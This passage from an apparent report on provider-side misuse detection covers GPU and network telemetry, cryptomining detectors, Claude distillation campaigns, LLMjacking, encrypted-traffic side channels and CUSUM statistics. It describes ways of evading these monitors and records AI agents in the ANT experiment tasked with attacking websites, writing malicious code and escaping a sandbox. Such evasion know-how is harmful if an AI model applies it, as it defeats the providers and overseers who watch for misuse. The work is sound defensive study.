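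Network traffic is easiest to collect from inside the data centre. In *Application identification in data centres*, Popeanga (2025) captured traffic without slowing the work down and distinguished three benchmark programs with perfect accuracy. Recognising one program among thousands is harder. A fully used 10-gigabit-per-second link carries 4.5 terabytes an hour, so a provider would probably keep summaries of who exchanged data with whom rather than full recordings.

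Even summaries can show how a customer is using its GPUs. The method in *LLMPrism* (2025), designed for companies that rent out machines for training, uses about a minute of network records to sort GPUs into jobs, on the principle that only GPUs working on the same job exchange data. A provider could use it to learn that a customer who used to run many small jobs now runs one job across hundreds of GPUs. An outside observer could not learn this from network traffic because, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, the distinctive traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. A steady power draw of 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, does not identify a building as an AI site either.

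Some of these signals reveal more than a broad class of work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, used 60 seconds of readings from seven GPU sensors to identify which of 26 types of neural network a job was training. Their best classifier was right 93 percent of the time. They included no inference or non-AI work, so the result doesn't show whether the readings can distinguish training from inference. It does suggest that a provider could learn something about the design of a customer's model, which the customer may consider a trade secret.

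Encrypted traffic can reveal even more. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) reports that an observer could identify the task of a group of cooperating AI agents from their encrypted exchanges with a model with about 85 percent accuracy, compared with 10 percent for guessing. The classifier chose from a known list of tasks, and a real customer's task might not be on any such list.

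### When the kind of work is the abuse

Covert cryptocurrency mining is the case where identifying the computation comes closest to showing that an account's purpose has changed. Mining means performing vast numbers of calculations in competition for newly issued coins. A thief who breaks into the translation company's account can mine at the company's expense and keep the proceeds. The company doesn't need to mine to translate documents, so a reliable finding that its machines are mining would justify an immediate warning.

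Mining is also fairly distinctive. Most miners work through a pool, which divides the calculations and rewards among them, and their machines exchange small, regular messages with the pool's server while they run. *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detected these exchanges in encrypted traffic from the timing and size of the messages. Its classifier scored 0.99 out of 1 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false positives, and usually identified the currency being mined.

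Their system then contacts the suspected pool server as a miner would and checks whether the reply follows a mining protocol. Shi and colleagues say this second step reduced false positives from an industry average of around 30 percent to below 5 percent. Few other kinds of misuse allow such a direct test. However, the ordinary traffic in their experiment came from a 2017 dataset of 25 users, so the system might do worse with the much more varied traffic of a cloud data centre.

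Other detectors work on the machine itself. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) used a processor's performance counters, and *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) used variation in GPU load, along with other measurements. *CryptoGuard* (2025) monitors the requests that programs make to a Linux operating system. It took about 85 seconds to reach a result, much less time than a thief needs to make money from mining, and average processor use rose from 0.29 to 0.35 percent while it ran. But software that reads such low-level data usually needs administrator access, as *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) notes, and a provider may not have that on a customer's rented machine.

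Electricity companies have found miners with much cruder data. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) reports that a public utility in Chelan County, Washington, found home mining operations in 2018 by looking for sustained jumps in electricity use. The utility then disconnected customers or fined those who exceeded the capacity of their service. This method works because homes rarely draw high power all day and night. Even in a measured sample of large commercial buildings, fewer than 1 percent had a load nearly that steady. Machines that run around the clock are normal in a data centre, so a provider would need the more specific signs.

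Mining is legal in many places, and some customers openly rent machines for it, so the same label would be unremarkable on their accounts. It indicates abuse at the translation company because the provider knows what that company does and can ask whether anyone there started the job.

### One class of computation, many purposes

Knowing the class of computation gives the provider much less information about most other harmful uses. In each hypothetical pair below, both customers could use the same model on the same chips.

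| Class of computation | Harmless use | Harmful use |
|---|---|---|
| Training a language model further | Teaching it a firm's past translations | Teaching it scam messages that worked |
| Speech recognition | Subtitling lectures | Transcribing tapped calls |
| Image recognition | Counting cars at a junction | Following members of a minority through a city |
| Modelling proteins | Designing a vaccine | Designing a toxin |
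| Guessing passwords | Testing a company's own accounts | Breaking into stolen accounts |

A measurement can still narrow the possibilities. If the translation company has only ever run inference and a classifier detects two weeks of training on hundreds of GPUs, the provider learns that the kind of work has changed. The company may be building a better translation model, which would be ordinary, or training a model to write convincing scams in thirty languages. Both jobs multiply matrices of the same sizes, pause to exchange results at the same intervals and draw less power at each update, so even a perfect classifier would label both "training".

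## What can the pattern of API requests reveal?

Instead of renting chips, many customers send requests over an API to a model that its developer runs on shared machines. One GPU may process requests from several customers at once, so its power draw reveals little about any of them. The developer can instead study how many requests each customer sends, when they arrive, how long they are, which model they call and which account pays. Suppose the translation company now sends each document to a language model through an API and gets the translation back.

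### What each feature suggests

| Feature | Change at the translation company | Possible cause for concern | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | Ten times as many requests | Someone else is using the account | A large new contract |
| Timing | Evenly spaced requests, day and night | A program has replaced the staff | An overnight queue of documents |
| Concurrency | 500 requests open at once, up from five | Someone wants as much output as possible before losing access | A deadline |
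| Token lengths | Short prompts and very long answers | The company is mass-producing text | It has started writing brochures |
| Model choice | A switch to the most capable model on its release day | The customer wants the model's abilities, not translations | An upgrade |
| Payment | The same card pays for 40 other accounts | One operator is using many names | A parent company pays the bills |
| Network address | Requests from an unfamiliar data centre | A thief has the access key | A new hosting supplier |
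| Links between accounts | Dozens of accounts start and stop together | One program is dividing work among them | They all use the same scheduling software |

Token lengths probably reveal the most about the kind of work. A translation is roughly as long as the original, so the company's output should be close in length to its input, though some languages need more tokens than others. If the company used to receive 1.1 tokens for each one it sent and now receives 20, the model is probably writing new text from short instructions.

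The rate of requests can show that a program is sending them. In one theft of model access, which Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, described, the account made more than 500,000 calls in less than eight hours. That is at least

500,000 requests ÷ 28,800 seconds ≈ 17 requests a second.

Programs send most API requests, so a rate faster than anyone can type is unsurprising. The translation company could reach the same rate by submitting a film archive one subtitle at a time. A high rate is more informative on an account that the provider expects a person to use, such as a student's chat subscription.

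### Linking accounts

An operator who wants to avoid attention can open many accounts and keep usage low on each. To see the whole operation, the provider has to work out which accounts belong together and add up their usage.

Some links between accounts are much stronger than others. Two accounts that share a payment card probably have a common owner, but two that share a network address may only share an office, a university or a mobile phone company that routes many subscribers through the same address.

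Timing can add to the evidence. Suppose two accounts each send requests in 10 percent of the minutes in a week. If they are unrelated and choose their minutes at random, both should be active in about

0.10 × 0.10 = 1 percent of minutes.

If two accounts are both active in 8 percent of the periods measured, one program may be controlling them. The provider should first compare them with other accounts in the same time zone, because people who keep the same office hours overlap more than chance predicts. Popular software can also make unrelated accounts active at the same time, for example by sending every user's requests on the hour.

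The provider can then run its usual checks on the group as if it were one customer. It still can't tell from the links alone who the customer is, because a reseller, a large company with an account for each department, and a fraud ring could all produce the same links.

### Three distillation campaigns

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. AI companies often do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the company accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing it with Claude in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averages

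16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account.

Over a month, the average account would have handled about 22 exchanges a day, which a single employee could easily send. A provider that looked at such an account on its own would have little reason to investigate. But some accounts were much busier than average. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came through "hundreds" of accounts, so if there were 500, each handled about 6,800 on average.

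Anthropic drew on both usage records and the prompts themselves. The table separates the two.

| Developer | Exchanges | Evidence from usage and account records | Evidence from prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Synchronised traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | Requests to write out reasoning, grade answers and reword politically sensitive questions |
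| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Hundreds of accounts of varied types; request metadata matching senior employees' public profiles | Tasks in coding, data analysis, tool use and computer vision; later, attempts to extract Claude's reasoning |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Tasks in coding and in using and coordinating tools |

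Some of the evidence came from neither kind of record. Other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms, and Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the developer's public product plans. The "request metadata" is hard to classify because Anthropic does not say what it contained. If it included names or email addresses, it was evidence of identity rather than usage.

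Usage and account records could have shown that the accounts were working together. They might also have shown a breach of Anthropic's regional rules, since the company does not sell commercial access to Claude in China. Either finding might have been enough to close the accounts, but would not have shown that anyone was training a model, because the developers reached Claude through proxy services that resell access to many customers. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A proxy that served only individual programmers could also have produced synchronised traffic and shared payments.

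To identify distillation, Anthropic relied heavily on the prompts' structure and focus. It gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, which looks harmless by itself. Anthropic became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. The number of requests is telemetry, but software has to compare the prompts to recognize them as variations. A provider that doesn't keep prompts would have to compare them in some other way, as OpenAI's 2026 system for customers with zero data retention is designed to do.

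MiniMax's switch to the new model is the most interesting usage signal, because Anthropic chose the release date and could watch how each customer responded. A business that depends on a model usually tests a replacement before moving half its work to it, while a developer that wants to copy the latest abilities has a reason to move at once. But some honest customers also upgrade on the first day, and Anthropic doesn't say how many.

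Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, early enough for the warning to be useful. Anthropic does not say whether usage records or prompts first raised suspicion. It also competes with the three developers and cites the campaigns to support export controls on chips. It published totals and examples rather than the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check how it traced the accounts.

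Comparing each account with its own past would probably have helped little here, since the operators may have used their accounts for distillation from the first day. The campaigns reached Claude through both Anthropic's API and outside cloud platforms, so one company's records might have covered only part of the traffic. Anthropic now shares technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities.

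### Stolen access to models

Criminals also steal access to models from paying customers, a crime that security researchers call LLMjacking. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases that its security business Mandiant handled that year. The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, and technology and transport companies. In several cases, the thieves switched on an AI service that the victim had never used.

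Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google's finding that the thefts can cause "large spikes in fraudulent cloud charges in a matter of hours". Covert cryptocurrency mining usually uses resources more gradually. Some victims lost more than $100,000 in a day, and at some organisations losses reached $1 million before anyone cut off the access.

A victim losing $100,000 a day would take ten days to lose $1 million. Anthropic's usage records normally show a request within five minutes. If other providers' records update as quickly, the delay in stopping such losses comes mainly from customers not watching their usage or not having an automatic limit. Sugue lists Google's recommendations, which include spending caps and quotas for each model. A cap limits the loss even if nobody knows who is making the requests.

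The theft is easier to recognise if the customer doesn't normally use generative AI. *Cloud Service Hijacking*, a guide from the security company Red Canary, says that such a business can monitor for any use of a model and expect few false positives. It is much harder to find a thief's requests among those of a business that does use these services. For this, Red Canary suggests looking for unfamiliar client software and for long-lived access keys where staff normally use temporary ones. If staff at the translation company normally used temporary keys, a request made with a long-lived one would be suspicious even if the day's total were normal.

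The start of a theft may also not show up in request volume. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) describes a group that collected API keys from code that programmers had shared publicly on GitHub, then tested each key by asking a model for a single token of output. These requests cost almost nothing, and the victim's detection tools missed them. A rule based on output length might have caught them, since a translation company rarely needs a one-token answer, although programmers send similar requests to check that a connection works.

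Another attacker repeatedly created and deleted short-lived service accounts, which are accounts for software rather than people, while watching the victim's billing page to see how much the attack was costing. Sugue reports that Google calls this "burn and rotate". Each account's usage might look small, but the organisation's total usage and number of new accounts would still rise.

Many thieves resell the access by pooling stolen keys behind a gateway, which sends each buyer's request through one of the keys. Sugue describes a service that sold unlimited access to advanced models for about $60 a month and passed almost $1 million of its costs to one victim. The victim's account would then show the same mixed usage as a resold account.

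Theft is easier to confirm than most other misuse because the provider can ask the customer whether it made the requests. If the translation company says it did not, the provider knows the use was unauthorised without reading any prompts. The provider still doesn't know whether the people who bought the access used it for homework or to attack other companies.

### Topics from encrypted traffic

Researchers have gone further and tried to infer what people are discussing with a model from the size and timing of encrypted messages. A model usually sends its answer in pieces as it generates them. Encryption hides the words but largely preserves the length of each piece:

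encrypted size = original size + a constant.

Someone watching the connection sees a sequence of packet lengths and pauses that varies with the answer. The company that runs the model doesn't need this pattern, since the prompts pass through its own machines. The pattern could be useful to an internet provider, a government, or a cloud company whose customer calls another firm's model from rented machines.

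*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an observer of encrypted traffic could pick out conversations about one sensitive topic. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to generate 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They also sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They then trained classifiers on the sizes and timings of the encrypted answers, holding back 20 of the 100 money-laundering questions for testing.

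McDonald and Bar Or projected how well an observer could find conversations about money laundering if only one in about 10,000 concerned that topic. For 17 of the 28 models, they projected that the observer could find a fifth of those conversations with no false positives. When they set the classifiers to find half, projected precision (the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic) stayed at 100 percent for only eight models. It fell to 10.5 percent for four others and lower for the rest.

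The 10.5 percent figure shows how fragile these projections are. It matches the result of a single false positive among about 2,340 unrelated test conversations, a fifth of the number collected. At that rate, 10,000 unrelated conversations would produce about 4.27 false positives, while the observer would find half of the one real conversation:

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 4.27) ≈ 10.5 percent.

The 100 percent figures therefore seem to rest on finding no false positives in a test of roughly that size. One false positive would have cut projected precision to about 4.5 percent, even when the observer sought only a fifth of the conversations. McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading the projections conservatively. They tested one topic and used single questions rather than long conversations, which might give an observer more information.

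OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI introduced defences between August and October 2025, after McDonald and Bar Or alerted them. Some other companies declined or did not respond. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text to each piece so that its length reveals less. In McDonald and Bar Or's test on one model, this lowered the classifier's score from 97.5 to 92.9 percent on a measure that combines precision with the share of target conversations found. They thought the remaining risk was probably too small to matter in practice with the methods then known.

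*NetEcho* (2025) examined defences in seven common types of deployment and found them ineffective. It reported an average success rate of 95 percent in recovering whole prompts and answers from encrypted traffic. Weiss and colleagues had earlier reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026).

These methods need much more detail than a monthly bill contains. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* shows how much information is lost when an observer has only totals. The researchers sent 60 prompts, ten in each of six categories, to ten models and repeated each prompt 100 times. They then tried to identify the model and the prompt's category from different parts of the traffic record.

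| Information available | Correct model, out of ten | Correct category, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| All the features tested | 96 percent | 67 percent, from responses alone |
| Total volume only | 30 percent, including direction of traffic | 37 percent, from responses alone |
| Guessing | 10 percent | 17 percent |

The total volume of one response is similar to the output token count that an API company records for each request. That count reveals something about the category, but much less than the full pattern of sizes and pauses does. Adding up a month of requests would remove even more of the pattern, so a billing record is unlikely to reveal a customer's topics the way these experiments did.

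One of the six categories was "adversarial requests". The classifiers found about 71 percent of these from the responses alone, but about a third of the requests they labelled adversarial belonged to another category. Their task was easier than a real provider's would be, because each category made up a sixth of the data. The ten models were also fairly small and ran on the researchers' own server.

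The experiments on groups of AI agents had a similar weakness. An agent is a program that uses a model to plan and carry out a task. An observer who saw just one agent's traffic could identify the group's task 66 to 78 percent of the time, according to *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. But accuracy fell from 83 to 52 percent when the classifier was tested on agents organised differently from those it had learned from. A customer could therefore reduce such a classifier's accuracy by reorganising its software, without changing its purpose.

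The practical limitations are considerable too. According to *Detecting Shadow AI*, an observer needs a place on the network to capture the traffic and a trained classifier for each agent and provider. Even then, the result is only a probability and does not identify which user or program sent the request.

### Harmful tasks that resemble ordinary ones

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, directly tested whether traffic patterns can separate harmful from harmless use. They recorded 3,114 runs of AI agents on 20 tasks. Three were misuse: attacking a website, writing malicious code and trying to escape from a restricted computing environment. The others included programming, answering questions and assessing scientific evidence. The researchers removed network addresses and message contents, then tried 13 existing traffic analysis methods.

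All 13 methods were more than 90 percent accurate, but the test contained 189 harmless runs and only 20 malicious ones, so a program that labelled everything harmless would have been right 90.4 percent of the time. Seven of the methods caught fewer than half of the malicious runs, including one that caught three and still scored exactly 90.4 percent. Some did much better, such as Deep Fingerprinting, which caught 17 and wrongly flagged two harmless runs.

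Detection depended heavily on the type of misuse. Four methods caught nearly all the website attacks but none of the runs that wrote malicious code or tried to escape. An agent attacking a website creates distinctive traffic as it scans pages and sends hostile commands, whereas writing malicious code looks much like writing any other code. Li and colleagues say the visible differences are mainly repeated attempts to get round security, more calls to the model and changes of strategy. These differences can sometimes be enough to detect misuse, since four other methods did fairly well on all three kinds.

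Requests to the model were particularly informative about the kind of work. Li and colleagues retrained eight methods to sort runs into five broad kinds of work, using only the traffic between the agent and its model. Average accuracy rose by 5.6 percentage points compared with using all the traffic, and fell by 4.3 points when they excluded the model requests. The best of the 13 methods still identified the right kind of work only 73 percent of the time. The methods often confused assessing scientific evidence with answering general questions, because both involve searching for information, reading it and writing an answer.

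The results for misuse may not carry over to new kinds of attack, because the training and test runs came from the same three malicious tasks. The website attacks, which were the easiest to detect, targeted a site that security specialists built for people to practice on. A tester hired by a company to find weaknesses in its website would send much the same traffic as a criminal looking for a way in.

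## How is a change in one customer's usage detected?

A customer's chip-hours, token counts and storage vary from day to day, so a provider needs a rule for deciding when a change is worth investigating. Bolton and Hand (2002), in *Statistical Fraud Detection*, describe fraud detection tools as ways of comparing observed data with expected values. A provider can look for a change of purpose the same way, but it first has to choose what to compare each customer with.

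### Three baselines

The customer's own past is the easiest baseline to get, and it works well for customers with regular habits. Bolton and Hand point to cardholders whose total spending climbs in a remarkably straight line, so that a sudden change of slope stands out. If the translation company has used about 1,000 GPU-hours a month for two years, 12,000 in one month is unusual. But this baseline doesn't help with a new customer, or with one that has misused the service since its first day. It also doesn't show whether other customers' usage is changing too. If a new law required subtitles on all films, every translation company might set off an alert in the same month.

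Comparing the company with similar customers would avoid those alerts. Bolton and Hand introduced one such method, peer-group analysis, in 2001. It finds the accounts that have behaved most like a given account, then checks whether that account continues to behave like them.

*Plastic Card Fraud Detection using Peer Group analysis* (Weston, Adams and colleagues, 2007) tested the method on about 4,000 busy credit card accounts. The researchers described each account by its number of transactions, the average amount, and how evenly the transactions fell across 17 categories, such as types of shop. They used three months of fraud-free records to find each account's closest matches. Every night in the fourth month, they compared the account's last seven days with those of its 100 most similar active peers, and flagged the account if its usage differed greatly from theirs. The method caught some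 frauds that did not look unusual among cardholders as a whole.

Comparing a customer with its peers fails when the peers are misbehaving too. Weston and colleagues suggest leaving out any account that has strayed from its own peer group, which helps if a few peers have turned to fraud but would help much less if most of the group had been fraudulent from the start. Many of the 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported might have matched one another and looked normal. Very large or unusual customers are also hard to assess this way because they have few peers. Microsoft would have struggled to find other customers whose usage resembled that of a national military at war.

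A third baseline is the customer's declared use, which can reveal a mismatch even when usage has never changed. Suppose the translation company says it will translate 50 million words a month through an API. At 1.3 tokens a word, the provider should expect about 65 million input tokens and a similar number of output tokens. If output has instead been 300 million tokens a month from the start, the usage doesn't match the declaration.

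This baseline is only as accurate as the customer's declaration. A customer planning misuse can declare more work than it has, and declarations go out of date as honest businesses grow. Harmful work that fits the declared amount and form, such as translating fraudulent letters, passes all three comparisons.

### Removing weekly cycles and growth

Before testing for a change, the provider has to remove the variation it can predict. A larger customer might average 10,000 GPU-hours a day, equivalent to about 417 chips running nonstop, with about 12,000 hours on each weekday and 5,000 on each weekend day. Its usage varies around those levels with a standard deviation of 1,000 hours, so if the variation is normally distributed, about two-thirds of days fall within 1,000 hours of the expected figure.

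If the provider ignored the weekly cycle, the standard deviation would be about 3,300 hours. A lasting rise of 1,000 hours a day would then be less than a third of a standard deviation and could go unnoticed for months. To avoid this, the provider can calculate

expected use = trend × day factor.

The factor is 1.2 for this customer's weekdays and 0.5 for its weekends. With a trend of 10,000 hours, the provider expects 12,000 on a Tuesday. If the customer uses 12,700, the excess is 700 hours, and the provider records an adjusted figure of 10,700.

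The trend allows for steady growth. A customer that starts at 10,000 hours a day and grows by 2 percent a month will be using an extra 1,000 hours a day after about five months, which would eventually set off an alert if the provider still expected 10,000. The provider should estimate the trend from records that end some weeks before the day it is testing. Otherwise the first weeks of a sudden rise will push up the estimated trend and partly hide the rise. Public holidays and busy seasons need their own factors.

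### Adding up small departures

The simplest test compares each day's usage with a limit, such as three standard deviations above the average. In this example, the provider would get an alert whenever a day's adjusted usage passed 13,000 hours. The test catches large jumps at once but is slow to catch modest ones. If average daily usage rose by 1,000 hours and stayed there, only about one day in 44 would pass the limit. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) attributes this weakness to the fact that the test does not use earlier observations.

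The statistician E. S. Page published a better test for small, lasting changes in 1954. It is called the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, because it adds up the excess from one day to the next. Each day the provider calculates

S<sub>t</sub> = max(0, S<sub>t−1</sub> + (x<sub>t</sub> − μ)/σ − k)

and raises an alert when S<sub>t</sub> reaches h. The symbols have these meanings:

- x<sub>t</sub> is the adjusted usage on day t.
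- μ is the baseline average, here 10,000 GPU-hours.
- σ is the standard deviation, here 1,000 GPU-hours.
- k is an allowance that the provider subtracts each day, here 0.5 standard deviations, or 500 hours.
- S<sub>t</sub> is the running total on day t, which starts at zero and never falls below it.
- h is the total that triggers an alert, here 5.

In the example below, the customer's usage rises on day 3 and stays higher.

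| Day | Adjusted GPU-hours | (x<sub>t</sub> − μ)/σ | After subtracting k | Running total S<sub>t</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,300 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 9,200 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 11,400 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 10,700 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 12,100 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 6 | 10,100 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 11,800 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 3.6 |
| 8 | 11,200 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 11,500 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.3 (alert) |

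Daily usage never came near 13,000 hours, so the daily limit would have missed the rise. The cumulative-sum test detected it on the seventh day.

The allowance k keeps the total low when nothing has changed. On a normal day the total falls by 0.5 on average, so it keeps returning to zero. After a lasting rise of one standard deviation, the total grows by 0.5 a day on average and takes about ten days to climb from 0 to 5. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, sets k at half the rise that the test should catch, so a k of 0.5 suits a rise of one standard deviation.

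Without the weekly adjustment, a typical weekday of 12,000 hours would add 1.5 to the total. The total would rise from zero at the start of Monday to 6 by Thursday, and the provider would get a false alert nearly every week.

### Speed against false alerts

A lower threshold detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. In an example from Xie and colleagues, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see on a graph. With a threshold of 2, the cumulative-sum test detected the rise 60 observations later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it sooner but would also have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

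SAS, a statistics software company, publishes a table of average waiting times for the test. The figures below come from that table, except the number of false alerts a day across 100,000 customers, which is calculated from the others. They apply when k is 0.5 and each day's usage is normally distributed and independent of the previous day's.

| Threshold h | Days between false alerts, one customer | False alerts a day, 100,000 customers | Days to catch a rise of 0.25σ | Days to catch a rise of 1σ | Days to catch a rise of 2σ |
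|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 335 | 298 | 77 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 931 | 107 | 142 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 2,553 | 39 | 251 | 12.4 | 4.7 |

With a threshold of 5, one customer sets off a false alert about once every two and a half years. That seems tolerable until the provider applies the test to everyone:

100,000 customers ÷ 931 days ≈ 107 false alerts a day.

This covers only rises in one metric. A sudden fall can also matter, since the customer may be moving its work elsewhere. Watching for both rises and falls halves the average interval between false alerts for each customer to 465 days, and doubles the total to about 215 false alerts a day. Whether staff could handle that many depends partly on how many real cases come in alongside them. Real usage is also less orderly than SAS's assumptions.

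Small rises take long to catch because they are smaller than the allowance. If usage rises by 250 hours a day and the test subtracts 500, the total tends to fall, and only a chance run of busy days will bring it to 5. A smaller k would help. According to SAS's table, setting k to 0.25 and h to 10 catches the same rise in 125 days and makes false alerts less than half as frequent, but a rise of 1,000 hours a day then takes 14 days to catch instead of 10.

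SigmaXL, another software company, cautions that such waiting times assume the user already knows the true average and standard deviation. A provider has to estimate them. An average taken from 16 days of records will typically be wrong by about

1,000 ÷ √16 = 250 hours.

If the estimate of a customer's normal usage is 250 hours too low, ordinary usage looks like a permanent rise of a quarter of a standard deviation. The customer will then set off a false alert about every 142 days instead of every 931. New customers will tend to set off more false alerts because the provider knows least about them.

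No test can avoid the trade-off altogether. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, worked out how quickly a test can respond when false alerts have to be rare. Lorden measured the average delay in the worst case, whenever the change comes and whatever the data looked like before it. As the Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) review *Beyond boundaries* recounts, much of this early work grew out of collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. For rare false alerts, the shortest possible delay is approximately

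delay ≈ ln(γ) ÷ I

where γ is the average number of days between false alerts, ln is the natural logarithm, and I is the information in each day's figure. Information here means how strongly a typical day after the change favours "usage has changed" over "usage is normal". For a rise of δ standard deviations in normally distributed data, I is δ²/2. A rise of one standard deviation gives 0.5 a day, and a rise of a quarter gives about 0.03, a sixteenth as much.

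The formula is more reliable for the growth in delay than for the delay itself. Raising h from 5 to 6 makes false alerts 2.74 times rarer, which should add

ln(2.74) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 2.0 days

to the time it takes to catch a rise of one standard deviation. SAS's figures go up by exactly that much, from 10.4 to 12.4 days. The logarithm is good news for a provider that can wait. To cut 107 false alerts a day to one, it has to make them 107 times rarer, which adds a little over nine days and brings the delay to about 20. For a rise of a quarter of a standard deviation, the same improvement would add about 150 days, even with a test designed for a rise that small.

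### Watching several metrics

A provider can also watch the mix of services a customer buys, the hours at which it uses them and the regions where it stores data. Running a separate test on each metric is simple, but each test adds false alerts. At the settings above, testing ten unrelated metrics would produce over 1,000 false alerts a day across 100,000 customers.

Testing all the metrics together can detect a change sooner, because information from unrelated metrics adds up. If four of them each rise by one standard deviation at once, each day supplies 2 units of information instead of 0.5, and Lorden's minimum delay falls to a quarter. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the same formula to detecting when a language model starts making things up. Its 33 measurements of each token supply about 3.5 units, so the theoretical minimum delay is 1.3 tokens if one false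 alarm per 100 tokens is allowed. But if only one of the provider's metrics changes, the others mostly add noise to the combined test.

Related metrics need more care. Suppose a customer's computing and storage usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. One day its computing is one standard deviation above average and its storage one below. Neither figure is unusual, but the combination is. Weston and colleagues measured such departures with the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how the metrics normally move together. For two metrics with departures a and b (in standard deviations) and correlation r, it is

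√[(a² − 2rab + b²) ÷ (1 − r²)].

The distance is about 4.5 for this customer. If both metrics had risen by one standard deviation, it would have been about 1.

A change in the mix of services is often better evidence of a new purpose than a change in volume. When a translation company wins more of its usual business, it tends to buy more of everything it already uses. Suppose instead that its monthly bill stays the same, but translation falls from 80 to 20 percent of it, storage stays at 20 percent, and speech-to-text, which the company had never used, makes up the other 60 percent. A test on total spending would miss this change, and growth in the company's usual business would not explain it.

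Credit card companies can use the same idea. Bolton and Hand describe customers who keep one card for petrol and another for groceries. An unusual type of purchase on the petrol card can be enough to trigger an alarm, however small the amount.

A provider should compare the share of each service directly, because a summary of the mix can miss a change. Weston and colleagues used entropy, which measures how evenly transactions are spread across categories. Entropy would rise in the example above, because the company now divides its spending among three services instead of two. But if the company replaced all its translation with speech-to-text, leaving 80 percent of the bill on speech-to-text and 20 percent on storage, entropy would not change.

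The same method can track timing and region, using the share of use that falls at night or in each country. A first purchase in a new country can be detected without a cumulative sum, because the customer's previous use there was zero. The purchase may still be innocent, for example because the provider cut its prices there or launched a new service. In that case, the customer's peers will probably make the same switch around the same time.

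### Slow drift

Honest customers' usage changes gradually, so Bolton and Hand recommend updating the baseline to avoid false alarms. But updating also makes gradual misuse part of the baseline.

Suppose the customer that averages 10,000 GPU-hours a day adds 10 hours to its daily use every day, which doubles its usage in 1,000 days. The provider compares each day with the average of the previous 30. That average lags behind current usage by 15.5 days of growth, or 155 hours, which is well within the test's 500-hour allowance, so the running total keeps falling back towards zero. It will reach 5 somewhat more often than a steady customer's total would, but anyone who checks the alert will find usage barely above last month's.

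If the provider had kept its original baseline of 10,000 hours, the same growth would have set off an alert within about 12 weeks, when usage was only 8 percent higher. But an honest customer's growth would also set off an alert, so a provider probably shouldn't rely on a fixed baseline alone. It could use a moving baseline to catch sudden changes and also review any customer whose usage is, say, 50 percent above its level at the last review. Removing a growth trend before testing hides gradual growth, just as a moving baseline does, so that review should use figures that still include the trend.

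Bolton and Hand also report a suggestion from telephone fraud research to leave very suspicious readings out of the baseline updates. This keeps a burst of misuse out of the baseline while staff investigate. It doesn't keep out slow drift, because no single reading looks suspicious. It can also leave a customer's baseline out of date after a sudden but legitimate expansion, so alerts continue until someone resets it.

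*INSIGHT-HPC* (Kadel, Li and Chen, 2026) describes a system that monitors a university computing cluster, where maintenance can shift a machine's normal temperature overnight. When the records show such an event, the system calculates averages and trends separately for the periods before and after it. A cloud provider could similarly start a new baseline once a customer has shown it the contract behind a jump in usage. If the provider did this after every jump without asking the customer why, it would treat misuse as normal usage.

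### Detectors built to find faulty hardware

Much of the recent work on detecting anomalies in hardware telemetry is about keeping machines healthy. *Seeing is believing* (Chen, Chien and colleagues, 2026) presents Unveil, a system for detecting faults that slow AI work without stopping it. Like a provider that does not read customers' content, Unveil uses only measurements from outside the customer's virtual machine or container. It takes about 400 measurements from each machine ten times a second and summarises them in overlapping three-second windows.

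Unveil compares each window with all earlier windows from the same run, using three detectors. The first measures how far each metric is from its average, the second uses Mahalanobis distance to look for unusual combinations of metrics, and the third is an isolation forest like the one in Kimpson's monitor. Unveil flags a window when at least two detectors agree, then compares it with a library of patterns that known faults produce.

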